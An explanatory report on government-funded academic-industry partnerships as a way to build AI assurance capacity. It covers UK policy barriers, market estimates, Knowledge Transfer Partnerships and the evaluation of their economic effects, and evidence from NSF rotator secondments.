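# Government-funded academic-industry partnerships as a route to building AI assurance capacity

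## What is AI assurance, and why do governments fund partnerships to build it?

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The company that built the system, the organisation that uses it, or an outsider, known as a third-party provider, can do this work. Providers report that they struggle to find staff with the right mix of skills. Governments have responded partly by funding partnership schemes that move people and know-how between companies, universities and public bodies. Some of these schemes are decades old and did not originally involve AI.

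### Evaluation, audit and assurance

The vocabulary is still loose. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which several UK regulators work together, notes that assurance is also called "auditing" and "assessment". The official wording has shifted too. BCS's June 2026 announcement of a new professional consortium, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, adds "safe, secure and working as intended" to "trustworthy". To see the differences, suppose a hospital is about to buy a model that reads chest X-rays and flags the ones likely to show a tumour.

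An evaluation is a test, such as running the model on two thousand old scans whose diagnoses the hospital already knows and counting the missed tumours and false alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. It reserves "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a vendor's claim that none of this hospital's scans went into the training data.

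In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions for an audit from aerospace practice: an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the level at which faults occur. For a hospital, the last condition is the hardest to meet. A model can do well on two thousand archived scans and still fail on the ward because the scanner software crops images differently or because the alert appears on a screen that nobody watches after six o'clock. Testing the model alone will find neither fault. Davis and colleagues narrowed 4,259 documents to 58 that dealt with audits of how an AI system fits together with its surroundings. Healthcare was the most common application, at about a third. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed a new audit method rather than applying an existing one, so the practice is young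 even in the field that has thought about it most.

Assurance is the widest of the three terms and includes both evaluation and audit. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. In their account, an AI audit checks outcomes for compliance failures, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers the process, continues throughout the system's life and tries to improve the system. At the hospital, assurance would involve interviewing the developers about how they chose their training scans, asking radiologists what they do when they disagree with the model, checking performance again after the next software update, and writing up the findings so that the hospital's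 board can act on them.

Brundage and colleagues use a broader definition of auditing. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its governance records and staff, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Kim and colleagues call much of this assurance. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it affects any claim about capacity, because "we can audit AI" might mean having one person who can run a benchmark or a team that can inspect a company.

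### Three places where the capacity can sit

The hospital could hire an assurance firm, which might use a test method that a university group developed. A public body, perhaps a regulator, might then have to judge the quality of the firm's report. Firms, universities and public bodies each need capable people, and strengthening one does not necessarily strengthen the others.

Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, describe two approaches to testing AI. UK police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. An organisation in the intelligence community built its own review and audit practices and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tests. Both approaches produce test results, but the second keeps far more of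 the expertise inside the public body. Karner and colleagues list "Skills are not developed in-house" among the limitations of third-party assurance, and they found government buyers who lacked the knowledge to judge the assurance services on offer. Their study rests on 15 interviews in a secretive sector, so it can't show how common the problem is, but outsourcing can limit in-house skills in less secretive sectors too. A scheme that places talented graduates in assurance firms could meet all its targets without improving the regulator's own ability to test AI.

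### The UK's diagnosis

In September 2025 the UK government named four barriers holding back third-party assurance.

The first is quality. A customer can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates of competence exist, but no organisation with accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one, and the technical standards that an assurer would test against are still in development. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. That figure needs some care. As DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) describes the same finding, it covers tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics, and mentioning a bad metric is a smaller sin than relying on one. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also produced the roadmap.)

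An assurer may need skills in machine learning, law, governance and standards, and nobody has settled which combination a given job requires. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that providers train their AI auditors in-house because the relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use to auditors. A year after the roadmap, *One year on*, from the technology industry's trade association techUK, still listed among the sector's problems that it had no agreed competency framework, unclear career paths and no professional body.

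The third barrier is access to information. To assure the X-ray model properly, an outside assurer may need the training data, the model's parameters or the record of changes since release. The vendor may refuse, citing commercial confidentiality. It may also be unsure what the assurer needs and worry about handing over too much.

The last barrier, innovation, arises because new AI capabilities require new tests, which developers and outside experts need to work out together. The government found that the UK had few forums where they could do this and that market incentives to invest were weak. Its AI Assurance Innovation Fund is one response.

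Brundage and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their review of outside assessments of the most capable AI models as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Assessments were one-off, usually done under confidential contracts, and voluntary for developers. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from limited checks that rely on the company's own information to an audit that could rule out significant deception by the company. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible. Adding testers would not be enough to change this, because even a skilled tester can't provide more than the lowest level of assurance without greater access.

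### How big is the market?

DSIT's 2024 study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of what they contribute to the economy. The total includes 84 specialised assurance companies, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 businesses that adopt AI and assure it in-house, so it is not a count of independent testers. The specialised companies, mostly small, account for about £0.36 billion of the gross value added. The study's count excludes universities and charities because they don't sell assurance commercially.

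The 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 and also cites the 2024 analysis for a count of "161 UK-based assurance firms". The 2024 study contains no such figure, and no combination of its four categories adds up to 161. It may count only those of the 524 suppliers to the UK market that have a UK base, but neither document explains it. The figure of 84 is probably more useful for judging independent capacity.

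The forecasts differ even more widely. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a summary of its economic analysis for DSIT, puts the market at £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of the present barriers in place. The roadmap gives £18.8 billion for the same year if the UK removes barriers to widespread AI adoption, but doesn't show how it reached that figure. From a 2024 base, the two forecasts imply growth of roughly 18% and 30% a year. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites one global projection that rises about 170-fold, from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. It notes that projections vary widely with definitions, and none of those given here estimates how many competent testers a government will have.

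### Why move people and not just documents?

The case for supplying missing knowledge by moving people, when publishing it would be cheaper, rests on the idea that much testing skill is tacit, which means that the person who has it can't fully put it into words. For example, an experienced tester sees the X-ray model make mistakes on a few images from a portable scanner and has a hunch about where to look next. A colleague at the next desk can pick up that skill over some months, but someone who only reads the final report probably can't.

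Some evidence from AI testing fits this, including the reliance on in-house training. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its failures. Brundage and colleagues report that the results depend on the tester's skill, and they recommend learning on the job in teams drawn from several organisations. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that people who make decisions about datasets often work without shared criteria, and that evaluators rarely document the choices that shape a test.

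DSIT also points out that developers watch their models being built and tested, so they know things that outsiders don't. It suggests that this may explain why they are the largest group of assurance suppliers. But the 35 members of the public in DSIT's focus groups felt that assurance delivered only by a profit-motivated developer would not be trustworthy. An obvious thing to try is moving some developers, or some of what they know, into other organisations, whose assurance the public might trust more.

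However, the argument treats three kinds of missing knowledge as one. Tacit skill has to be passed on by people working side by side, confidential information requires access rights and a secure place to view it, and knowledge that simply went unrecorded could be shared through better documents. Brundage and colleagues want audit methods written up thoroughly enough for a second auditor to repeat them, and the more that effort succeeds, the weaker the case for moving people becomes. None of these works measures how much testing skill people pass on during a placement. Such a transfer is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from the track record of actual schemes.

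### Why public money, and what are the alternatives?

Frontier Economics gives four reasons why the AI assurance market falls short of its potential: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. All four apply in the hospital's case. The hospital can't tell a careful assurer from a sloppy one, so it has little reason to pay more for the careful one. If it does pay for a thorough check, every other hospital using the same model benefits for free. Assurance firms hesitate to invest because they don't know what rules or products are coming, and nobody wants to be the first to build around a standard that others may ignore.

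Training also has a spillover, because a firm that spends a year turning a data scientist into an AI auditor may lose that person to a competitor. This is a general argument from labour economics, not a finding about AI assurance, although small assurance firms do report trouble keeping skilled staff.

Firms also have private incentives to invest in assurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) notes earlier research suggesting that market forces may be a strong incentive to improve assurance and expand the industry. techUK says investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, though as a trade body it has reason to be upbeat about demand. Frontier Economics expects the market to grow several-fold even with many barriers still in place. A subsidy could therefore pay for work that firms would have done anyway. Economists use the term "additionality"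 for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the scheme. The case for public money seems strongest where additionality is likely to be large, such as in shared test methods and training that benefits a whole field.

Instead of funding partnerships, governments can hire testers directly or buy assurance from firms. The UK hired its own for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests and researches advanced AI. In-house teams build lasting expertise, but Karner and colleagues say they take a lot of resources to set up, and Brundage and colleagues think most governments persistently struggle to recruit and keep enough of these specialists. Buying assurance from firms is quicker to start and leaves the cost of training with industry. But the skills also stay with industry, and public purchasing can be slow. One official told Karner and colleagues that "you can't develop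 and buy models the same way as tanks".

Legal powers are the remaining alternative. The regulators in the DRCF can already investigate firms and hold them accountable for how their AI systems operate. These powers help with access, which training cannot supply. But a regulator that can demand to see the X-ray model still needs somebody who knows how to assess it. Brundage and colleagues favour audits by private organisations under public oversight, which would also need officials who can recognise a bad audit.

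Partnerships let a government borrow or share people who can do AI assurance when it can't hire enough of them. Of the four main kinds of partnership, only testing programmes were created because of AI. The other three are used for many purposes, and most of the measured evidence on them comes from other fields.

| Scheme | Who moves | Who pays | Who is meant to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Transfer Partnership (KTP) | A graduate, called the associate, whom a university or research body employs to work on a project inside a business | Government and the business | Mainly the business, but also the associate and the university |
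| Secondment | An employee, who joins another organisation for a time and then returns | The lender, the host or a public grant, depending on the deal | The host during the stay, the lender after the return |
| Co-funded post | Often nobody; a researcher, lecturer or doctoral student works on questions that a university and a company share | Public money and the company | The university, the company and the post-holder |
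| Publicly funded AI testing programme | Testers, or the systems and data they need | Mainly government, sometimes with help from companies | Assurance firms, users of AI and the public body itself |

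## How do Knowledge Transfer Partnerships work, and what have they achieved?

Through Knowledge Transfer Partnerships (KTPs), Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, part-funds graduates to carry out projects inside businesses for one to three years. The scheme is more than 45 years old and aims to help businesses innovate and grow. The best evidence on its results is the *Knowledge Transfer Partnerships Evaluation* (2023), which Innovate UK commissioned from the consultancy SQW on behalf of UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body that Innovate UK belongs to. The evaluation found that businesses with a KTP grew faster than similar businesses without one. It did not measure whether anyone became better at testing AI, although at least two KTPs have had that aim.

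### From application to final report

Suppose a fifteen-person assurance firm wants to test X-ray models like the one the hospital is buying. It can run a benchmark, but nobody there knows how images from different scanners cause errors in these models. A university group has this knowledge but no time to help.

The firm and the university first have to find each other. In SQW's survey, 38% of the businesses had worked with the same academic before. If the firm and the university haven't met, a Knowledge Transfer Adviser appointed by Innovate UK can introduce them. The university then leads the application. Innovate UK withdraws it from the competition if the adviser doesn't support it.

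Under Innovate UK's Knowledge Transfer Partnership (KTP) rules for the first round of 2026–27, assessors award up to ten marks each for impact, challenge, innovation and cohesiveness. Cohesiveness means roughly that the parts of the project fit together and all three partners benefit. The round opened on 2 February 2026 and closed on 1 April, and applicants heard the result on 14 July.

The application can't name the graduate, so the university recruits only after winning the grant, which can take up to nine months. The university employs the graduate, known as the associate, who spends most of the project at the firm. About three quarters of the associates in SQW's study already had a master's degree or a doctorate. Before work starts, the firm and the university must agree in writing who will own any intellectual property.

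A manager at the firm supervises the associate day to day. An academic gives at least half a day a week, which in this case might mean going through a batch of odd X-ray results together. The supervisors meet monthly. In the years that SQW studied, a steering group met every four months and the adviser visited about as often. Associates also had two weeks of training and a budget for courses, though those who used it typically spent less than £500. The arrangement is close to the side-by-side work needed to pass on tacit skill, except that the associate, who links the academic and the firm, is often still learning the skill.

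At the end of the project, the partners submit a final report, which Innovate UK's assessors grade. The university must also publish at least two academic papers or two pieces for industry. Under Innovate UK's *Knowledge Transfer Partnership (KTP)* rules for the second round of 2026–27, this requirement helps keep the grant from counting as a subsidy. For the same reason, the partners must make the project's outputs openly available, and the firm can't gain a selective advantage from them. These conditions could deter an assurance firm whose main product is its test method, but they also let other testers read about the method and try it themselves.

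Of 2,774 projects that Innovate UK approved and closed between 2010 and 2020, 620 never started or stopped early without a final report. Often the business's priorities had changed, or the partners couldn't find or replace the right associate. Even a successful project can take five months from the opening of a round to a decision, nine months of recruitment and two years of work. That total of more than three years is long compared with the gap between new AI models.

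### Who can take part, and who pays?

The third round of 2026–27 closed on 14 October 2026, with up to £12.5 million on offer. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Knowledge Transfer Partnership (KTP)*, the business must be registered in the UK and have at least two full-time-equivalent employees and the characteristics of a company with high growth potential. Applicants were expected to plan 24-month projects or explain why they needed longer. In the two previous rounds, they could choose any length from 12 to 36 months.

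Innovate UK gives priority to six industrial sectors. One of them, Digital and Technologies, includes AI and cyber security, so the X-ray testing project would fit. An application from a company that only wanted its model tested once would probably fail, because Innovate UK won't fund a project if contract research could achieve something similar. It also wants to know how the new knowledge will stay in the business.

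Public bodies can't host an associate. Innovate UK excludes central government departments and the devolved administrations, and it gives "a public sector organisation" as its example of an ineligible business partner. AISI is part of a central government department, DSIT, so it can't use a KTP to bring in an X-ray specialist, and neither could a regulator. The exclusion is recent for at least some public bodies. Startup Networks' *Knowledge Transfer Partnership (KTP)*, a repost of the official notice for a round in summer 2025, lists an "eligible public sector organisation" among the possible partners. A regulator can now benefit only indirectly, for example by hiring a former associate or reading the publications.

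In the first two rounds of 2026–27, Innovate UK put the typical eligible cost of a project at £8,500 a month, or £204,000 over 24 months. The table shows how that total is split if the business gets the highest grant rate available to it.

| Host business | Highest grant rate | Grant | Business pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized | 67% | £136,680 | £67,320 |
| Small or medium-sized, in Wales | 75% | £153,000 | £51,000 |
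| Large | 50% | £102,000 | £102,000 |

The business must also pay for its own staff's time, any capital equipment and bringing the results to market. The October round's £12.5 million would fund about 90 projects, on subjects from fusion energy to video games, if they were all two-year projects at small English firms.

The business helps fund the project and choose the problem, so a conflict of interest can arise when the project tests the business's own AI. Innovate UK prevents one kind of conflict by barring anyone on the academic team from being a director or consultant of the business.

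### Two projects on testing AI

Advai, a company founded in 2020, tests AI systems for customers that include the Ministry of Defence. In November 2023 it announced a KTP with the University of York's computer science department. *Awarded an Innovate UK KTP scheme* (Carruthers, 2023) describes a plan to build an automated platform for testing and assuring AI systems. The platform would link a user's broad requirements to the tools that produce evidence. For example, a hospital might ask whether a model is safe to use with portable scanners, and the platform would help turn that question into specific tests.

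The University of York was a natural partner because it specialises in the assurance of safety-critical systems, and its *Knowledge Transfer Partnerships* page offers similar projects to companies that develop robots and autonomous systems. The project would also build assurance skills in a third-party provider, where the UK government says they are in short supply. Advai already described itself as a partner of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that later became AISI. Carruthers was announcing a new project, so the post gives its aims but no evidence of whether the platform worked, whether customers trusted it or where the associate went next.

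The Airbus project has finished. The associate, Matthew Hopkins, worked at the company's cyber laboratory in Newport on AI that detects cyber attacks (Cardiff University, 2025). Attackers keep changing their techniques, so a detector trained on past attacks may miss new ones. They may also disguise an attack to fool the detector. The project produced methods for testing a detector against both problems and improved Airbus's understanding of how to explain a model's decisions. The partners wanted to build this knowledge into the security operations that protect 130,000 Airbus employees.

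This partnership mainly built skill in a company that assures its own systems. Airbus's head of cyber innovation said the project was making a real change to how the organisation used AI. Cardiff's researchers gained experience they can take to other partners. Hopkins has since found a job in the field, though the university doesn't name the employer.

The main evidence from outside the partnership is Innovate UK's grade of "outstanding", which the university reports. This is a good sign, but assessors base these grades on the project's final report, so the grade is weaker evidence than a trial of the test methods would be. Cardiff University's account contains no figures on how many weaknesses the new tests found or how much the detectors improved, and no mention of a trial by anyone outside the project. Airbus and Cardiff had already worked together for more than a decade and opened two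 joint research centres, so they might have done some of this work without a KTP.

### What did participants think would have happened anyway?

The doubt about the Airbus project is a doubt about additionality. One way to estimate it is to ask the people involved.

SQW looked at 2,154 completed projects in 1,868 businesses. Innovate UK and the scheme's other public funders spent £223 million on grants, including about £4 million for projects that did not finish. The records were patchy, and SQW's report puts the number of associates at 2,246 in one place and more than 3,000 in another. SQW surveyed 86 of the businesses, 93 academics and 400 associates.

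About two thirds of the 86 businesses said their project would probably or definitely not have gone ahead without the grant. Nearly all the others thought it would have been smaller, slower or different in kind, and only one said it would have gone ahead unchanged. SQW also asked all three groups whether they would have had the same benefits without the KTP.

| Group | No benefits without the KTP | Later, smaller or different benefits | The same benefits anyway |
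|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Associates | 17% | 66% | 13% |
| Academics | 45% | 52% | 2% |

These answers probably overstate the scheme's benefits, because the respondents had received public money and some had to imagine how their company or career would have gone without a KTP several years earlier. Even so, a third of the businesses said that the KTP had mattered less than other factors, such as their own earlier research or the state of the economy. The sample included only 86 businesses, so the margin of error is up to ten percentage points either way.

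Of the businesses surveyed, 81% had already invested in research and development and 64% had already worked with academics, although KTPs are partly meant to help companies with little experience of either. If assurance follows the same pattern, KTPs will mostly go to firms that already know a university group and develop their own tests. That could still be useful, but it would do less to bring new providers into the market.

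### Comparing businesses with and without a KTP

SQW also compared how businesses with and without KTPs changed over time, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two similar firms each employ 100 people. The one with a KTP grows to 130, and the other grows to 110. Subtracting the second firm's 10 new jobs from the first firm's 30 gives an estimated KTP effect of 20 jobs.

The subtraction is valid only if the first firm would also have grown to about 110 without its KTP. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. It fails if the first firm would have reached 130 anyway, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison firms.

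SQW began with 10,000 companies from Beauhurst, a commercial database, all in industries where at least two businesses had done a KTP. It then estimated each company's probability of doing a KTP, or propensity score, from its age, size in 2009, sector, legal status, credit rating and whether Beauhurst was tracking it as a high-growth firm. SQW paired each KTP business with the company whose score was closest. The paired companies would often be fairly similar, although two quite different companies can have the same score. Staff numbers and turnover came from official business records, and 1,658 of the KTP businesses had enough data for the analysis.

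Matching removed most of the visible differences between the KTP businesses and the comparison group. Manufacturers made up 37% of the KTP businesses and 11% of the original pool. After matching, they made up 32% of the comparison group, which was still a statistically significant difference. The KTP group also still had a higher share of medium-sized businesses, at 19% against 16%.

SQW then ran a regression that allowed for permanent differences between businesses and for a different underlying growth trend in each group. Apart from the estimated effect of the KTP, staff numbers rose about 2.5% a year faster in the supported group than in the comparison group. SQW sensibly subtracted this gap as a steady trend, but the gap also suggests that the matched groups were less alike than their scores implied.

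The table gives the results. SQW worked with natural logarithms, so converting a coefficient into a percentage means raising *e* to the power of the coefficient and subtracting one. For employment in the first year after a project, *e*^0.167 − 1 is 0.18, or 18%. This is the gap between the two imaginary firms above, since 130 is 18% more than 110.

| Year | Employment coefficient | Extra employment | Turnover coefficient | Extra turnover |
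|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of the KTP | 0.077 | 8% | 0.090 | 9% |
| Second year | 0.146 | 16% | 0.140 | 15% |
| Third year | 0.180 | 20% | 0.193 | 21% |
| First year after it | 0.167 | 18% | 0.157 | 17% |
| Second year after | 0.124 | 13% | 0.120 | 13% |
| Third year after | 0.076 | 8% | 0.068 | 7% |

All twelve estimates are statistically significant, and SQW found positive effects with every other version of the model it tried. SQW rates this analysis three on a five-point scale for the strength of evaluation methods, where a randomised trial normally scores five.

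Small businesses grew faster in percentage terms, which is relevant because most specialised AI assurance companies are small. In the first year after a project, the estimated gain in staff was about 23% for businesses with fewer than 100 employees and 11% for larger ones. The median business in the smaller group had 15 employees, so for a firm like the X-ray tester the estimate means three or four extra people. Similarly, about three quarters of the surveyed businesses that reported more jobs because of a KTP put the increase at between one and five.

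SQW found no significant effect on productivity, measured as turnover per employee, because turnover and staff numbers rose by about the same proportion. SQW points out that this measure is noisy and that new employees take time to become fully productive. Yet 52% of the surveyed businesses said that a KTP had already raised their productivity. The official data may be too crude to detect a real improvement, or the businesses may have overstated the benefits of a project they liked. This disagreement is a reason to treat the survey's other results with caution too.

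### How much of the growth did KTPs cause?

Matching companies on age, size and credit rating doesn't account for how ambitious their directors are, because no database records that. A director who is determined to expand may be more likely to apply for a KTP, and also more likely to hire people whether or not the company gets one.

SQW had one comparison group that could have helped, made up of businesses that had won a KTP but never started it. They were presumably just as keen when they applied as the businesses that went ahead, yet they grew more slowly. But SQW considered this group unreliable because it differed from the KTP businesses in measurable ways. Some had also dropped out because their priorities had changed, which may happen when a company is in difficulty.

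The timing of the growth is harder to explain, because it starts in the first year, when many projects have barely produced anything. The extra staff can't include the associate, who is employed by the university. The result surprised SQW, which offers two explanations. Associates may have made some quick improvements alongside their main project, as several case studies describe. Alternatively, the KTP may have been part of a wider push for growth.

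The figures for larger businesses make it seem more likely that many companies start a KTP when they are already about to expand. The median KTP business with at least 100 employees had a turnover of £38.5 million. SQW's first-year estimate for this group is an 8% increase in turnover, or about £3.1 million for the median business. One graduate is unlikely to have brought in that much within months of arriving.

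The advantage also shrinks after the project, from 18% more staff to 13% and then 8%. SQW describes the effect as sustained for three years, and it is still statistically significant at that point, but it has shrunk by more than half. A KTP may partly bring forward growth that would have come later, as 32% of the surveyed businesses said they would have had at least some of the benefits later without it.

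KTPs probably caused part of the extra growth. The businesses had specific problems and got specialist help, and in some case studies new sales can be traced directly to the associate's work. The regression doesn't show how much of the growth came from the scheme, because it can't separate the effect of the KTP from that of everything else an ambitious company does in the same year.

### Why the two rates of return don't compare

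SQW estimated that KTPs returned between £4.20 and £5.50 for every pound spent. It converted the extra turnover into gross value added, deducted 29.3% for sales that KTP businesses had probably taken from competitors, and credited the scheme with either 60% or 80% of what remained. It then added a small amount for the higher pay of associates who had left the host business. The total benefit was between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion in 2020 prices. The costs were £264 million of public money and £147 million from businesses.

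SQW uses the 60% or 80% figure to account for the wider push for growth. This is a reasonable attempt, but the percentages come from the survey question about how much the KTP had mattered compared with other factors. Self-reported benefits therefore affect the final figure, even though the growth estimates come from official data.

An earlier study by Warwick Economics & Development found a higher return of £7.50 to £8 for every pound of grant, according to Innovate UK's *Reports highlight economic impact of business innovation funding*. A reader comparing the two results might conclude that KTPs had become worse value.

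However, the earlier figure leaves out what businesses paid. In SQW's accounts, businesses contributed about 56p for every pound of public money, and leaving that out raises SQW's own return to between £6.50 and £8.60. That range contains the earlier one, but this is not strong confirmation. Previous studies estimated the benefits from what businesses reported, while SQW used difference-in-differences, and two methods with different weaknesses can reach similar answers by chance.

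SQW's lower range is the better guide to whether the projects were worth their full cost. It still leaves out some costs, such as the time universities spend running KTPs, and it doesn't count what the universities learned as a benefit. It also leaves out the main public benefit of assurance. For example, if a tester stops a hospital from buying a model that misses tumours, the benefit to patients doesn't appear in the tester's turnover.

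### Where does the skill end up?

Nearly all the associates (93%) said that a KTP had improved their technical and research skills, and 87% of the businesses said that it had improved their technical knowledge. These are self-assessments, and SQW did not test anyone's skills or knowledge.

Of the 400 associates in the survey, 195 took a job with the host business when the project ended. By the time of the survey, 114 of them had left, so only a fifth of all the associates were still there. Another 47% worked elsewhere in industry and 17% in academia. About one in seven had other employment, including self-employment. Few associates can have gone to public bodies, as you would expect from a scheme that places graduates in companies.

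The host therefore loses much of the skill within a few years unless colleagues have picked it up. An industry as a whole loses less, as 85% of associates who had moved to other companies said they had shared what they learned with a later employer.

Universities also keep some of the skills that KTPs build. Three quarters of the academics said that a KTP had made their teaching more relevant to industry. One academic, who became a member of the British Standards Institution and contributed to several international standards, believed that work on KTPs had helped. A similar route could be valuable in AI assurance, which still lacks agreed technical standards, although that academic's project was not about AI assurance.

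About a quarter of the surveyed businesses' projects were in AI, digital technology or advanced computing. SQW did not report separately on assurance, but it found that a business's sector did not strongly predict how much it grew. This is some reason to think an assurance firm would grow about as much as any other.

Growth is a poor measure of skill in this market, though, because customers struggle to tell good assurance from bad. The fifteen-person firm could complete a KTP, hire four more people and sell twice as many reports while still missing the faults that portable scanners cause. To check whether its testing had improved, a researcher could give the firm a set of X-ray models with known faults before the project and a comparable set afterwards, and count how many faults it found each time. A similar firm without a KTP would need to take the same two tests, to show how much the first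 firm might have improved over those two years anyway.

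## Who learns from a secondment, the lender or the host?

A KTP places a graduate in a business, whereas in a secondment an employer lends out someone who already works for it. The best evidence shows gains for the lender, even though the host gets a skilled person at once and the lender has a gap to fill. Two studies found that when American academics returned from a spell at a government funding agency, their colleagues went on to win more money from that agency. Neither study was about AI or measured what the agency learned.

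### Why a returning colleague can teach what a new hire can't

*Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, 2019) starts from a trade-off between sharing knowledge easily and bringing in new knowledge. Long-standing colleagues trust each other and know whom to ask, so tacit knowledge spreads easily among them, but over time they come to know much the same things. An outside hire brings new knowledge but has few ties in the organisation at first, and established staff may be slow to ask a stranger for advice or to take it.

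A secondment can combine the advantages of being an insider at the host and at the lender, a position Kolympiris and colleagues call "double embeddedness". Suppose a regulator has set up a small team to test X-ray models, and a university lends it a lecturer for eighteen months. She sees which faults the team worries about, which evidence it distrusts and how it settles borderline cases, much of which never appears in the regulator's guidance. When she returns to the university, colleagues who have known her for ten years can ask her about it over lunch. A KTP associate, by contrast, often starts as an outsider in both organisations.

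### Academics on loan to the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation funds American research in every field except medicine. Since 1970 it has borrowed academics, known as rotators, to help run its peer review. Rotators usually stay for one or two years. They chair review panels, give applicants feedback and help decide who gets a grant. In 2016 they made up 28% of the agency's scientific workforce. Almost all return to the university they came from.

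This gave Kolympiris and colleagues a way to measure learning. If a rotator brings home useful knowledge about NSF, others in the department should win more NSF money. The researchers obtained a list of rotators through a freedom of information request and focused on the 203 who had served for up to two years between 2004 and 2009. They needed full career histories for the rotators and the people around them, which reduced the sample to 37 departments. They looked only at scientists who had won nothing from NSF in the five years before the rotator left, because these people had the most to learn, though some had held older NSF grants.

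The authors matched rotators' colleagues with scientists elsewhere in two steps. They first looked for departments without a rotator that were in the same field and had a similar size and average h-index. (A scientist with an h-index of ten has ten papers that have each been cited at least ten times.) Within those departments, they then looked for scientists who resembled the rotator's colleagues. If a rotator's biochemistry department in Iowa matched one in Missouri, for instance, they compared the Iowa scientists only with those in Missouri, and dropped anyone in Iowa who had no counterpart there. The final sample had 431 scientists, 101 with a rotator in their department and 330 without.

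In the five years after the rotator's return, the scientists with a rotator raised an average of $201,505 each from NSF, compared with $69,169 for the others. A regression that also allowed for seniority, publications, university ranking and other differences estimated the rotator's effect at $138,367. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about $46,000 to $230,000, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

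The study uses difference-in-differences, as SQW's evaluation of KTPs does, but there was no earlier difference to subtract because the sample was limited to people who had raised nothing in the earlier period. For the same reason, the sample can't show whether the two groups already had different trends. The study therefore also compared trends among all the departments' staff, including those with grants, and found no significant difference before the secondments.

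They also tried other comparison groups, and the main estimate turned out to be the highest of the four.

| Comparison group | Extra NSF money per scientist |
|---|---|
| Similar scientists in similar departments | $138,367 |
| All scientists without recent NSF grants in similar departments | $116,372 |
| Similar scientists, whatever their department | $110,009 |
| Scientists in a related department at the rotator's own university | $93,310 |

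All four figures are statistically significant. The paper favours the top one because it comes from the strictest matching, which is reasonable, but the bottom one has the advantage of comparing departments within the same university. These departments share a grants office, promotion rules and pressure to raise money, so none of these can explain the gap between them. An effect of around $100,000 seems a safer reading than $138,000.

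Some of the details fit the theory. Each extra year that the rotator had worked in the department before leaving added about $12,000 to the effect, as you would expect if old ties help knowledge to spread. Colleagues who worked on similar topics gained much more than those who did not. The extra money arrived mainly in the second and third years after the rotator's return, which makes sense because people need time to write an application and wait for a decision.

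For anyone designing a scheme, the most important finding is the difference between short and long stays. The estimated effect was about $18,000 for secondments of under 16 months, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and about $245,000 for longer ones. Academics who choose to stay longer may differ in other ways, and each half of the sample had only about 200 scientists, so 16 months is not a precise threshold. Still, the result casts some doubt on short placements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has reviewed a scheme that moves federal cyber security staff between agencies for six to twelve months to bring back new skills. If cyber skills take as long to learn as knowledge of NSF, many of those staff will return too early.

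### What did the rotators bring home?

Kolympiris and colleagues describe three kinds of help. Rotators pointed colleagues towards topics and programmes that NSF was keen to fund. They advised on how to present a project so that it would appeal to reviewers. They also explained procedure, including what the instructions meant and what happened to an application after it arrived. One rotator said, "I came back knowing how funding decisions were made".

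The researchers interviewed ten rotators and fifteen people from rotators' departments. They asked the fifteen only whether a colleague had ever helped with an NSF application, without mentioning the rotator. Ten of the fifteen had no recent NSF money, and six of those ten named the rotator as a valuable source of help. The other five already had grants and said they had not needed help. Rotators helped mostly in one-to-one meetings, though some also gave seminars.

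NSF doesn't release data on individual rejected applications, so the researchers couldn't check directly whether rotators' colleagues applied more often or did better when they applied. They think the applications improved. Rotators said their colleagues were already submitting as many as they could manage, and the grants those colleagues won were no larger than usual.

A less flattering explanation is that NSF officials may have favored applications from a former colleague's department. To guard against this, the agency bars rotators from applying for its grants during their stay and from handling applications from recent collaborators. The authors also give several reasons to doubt this explanation.

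One piece of evidence against favouritism comes from the few rotators who moved to a new university after leaving NSF. If friends at the agency were doing favours, the rotators' old colleagues might have benefited too. But the old colleagues' average funding hardly changed, at about $108,000 before and after, while the new colleagues' average rose from about $55,000 to $102,000. The paper treats this result cautiously, since someone who changes university may not have been close to the people left behind.

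Favouritism should also lead NSF to fund weaker projects. In a comparison of grants from 2009, those held by rotators' colleagues had produced an average of 6.0 papers, against 6.8 for grants in other departments, with almost the same number of citations. Neither difference was significant. None of the colleagues in the sample had won a grant or written a paper with the rotator, so the rotators were not simply doing the work themselves.

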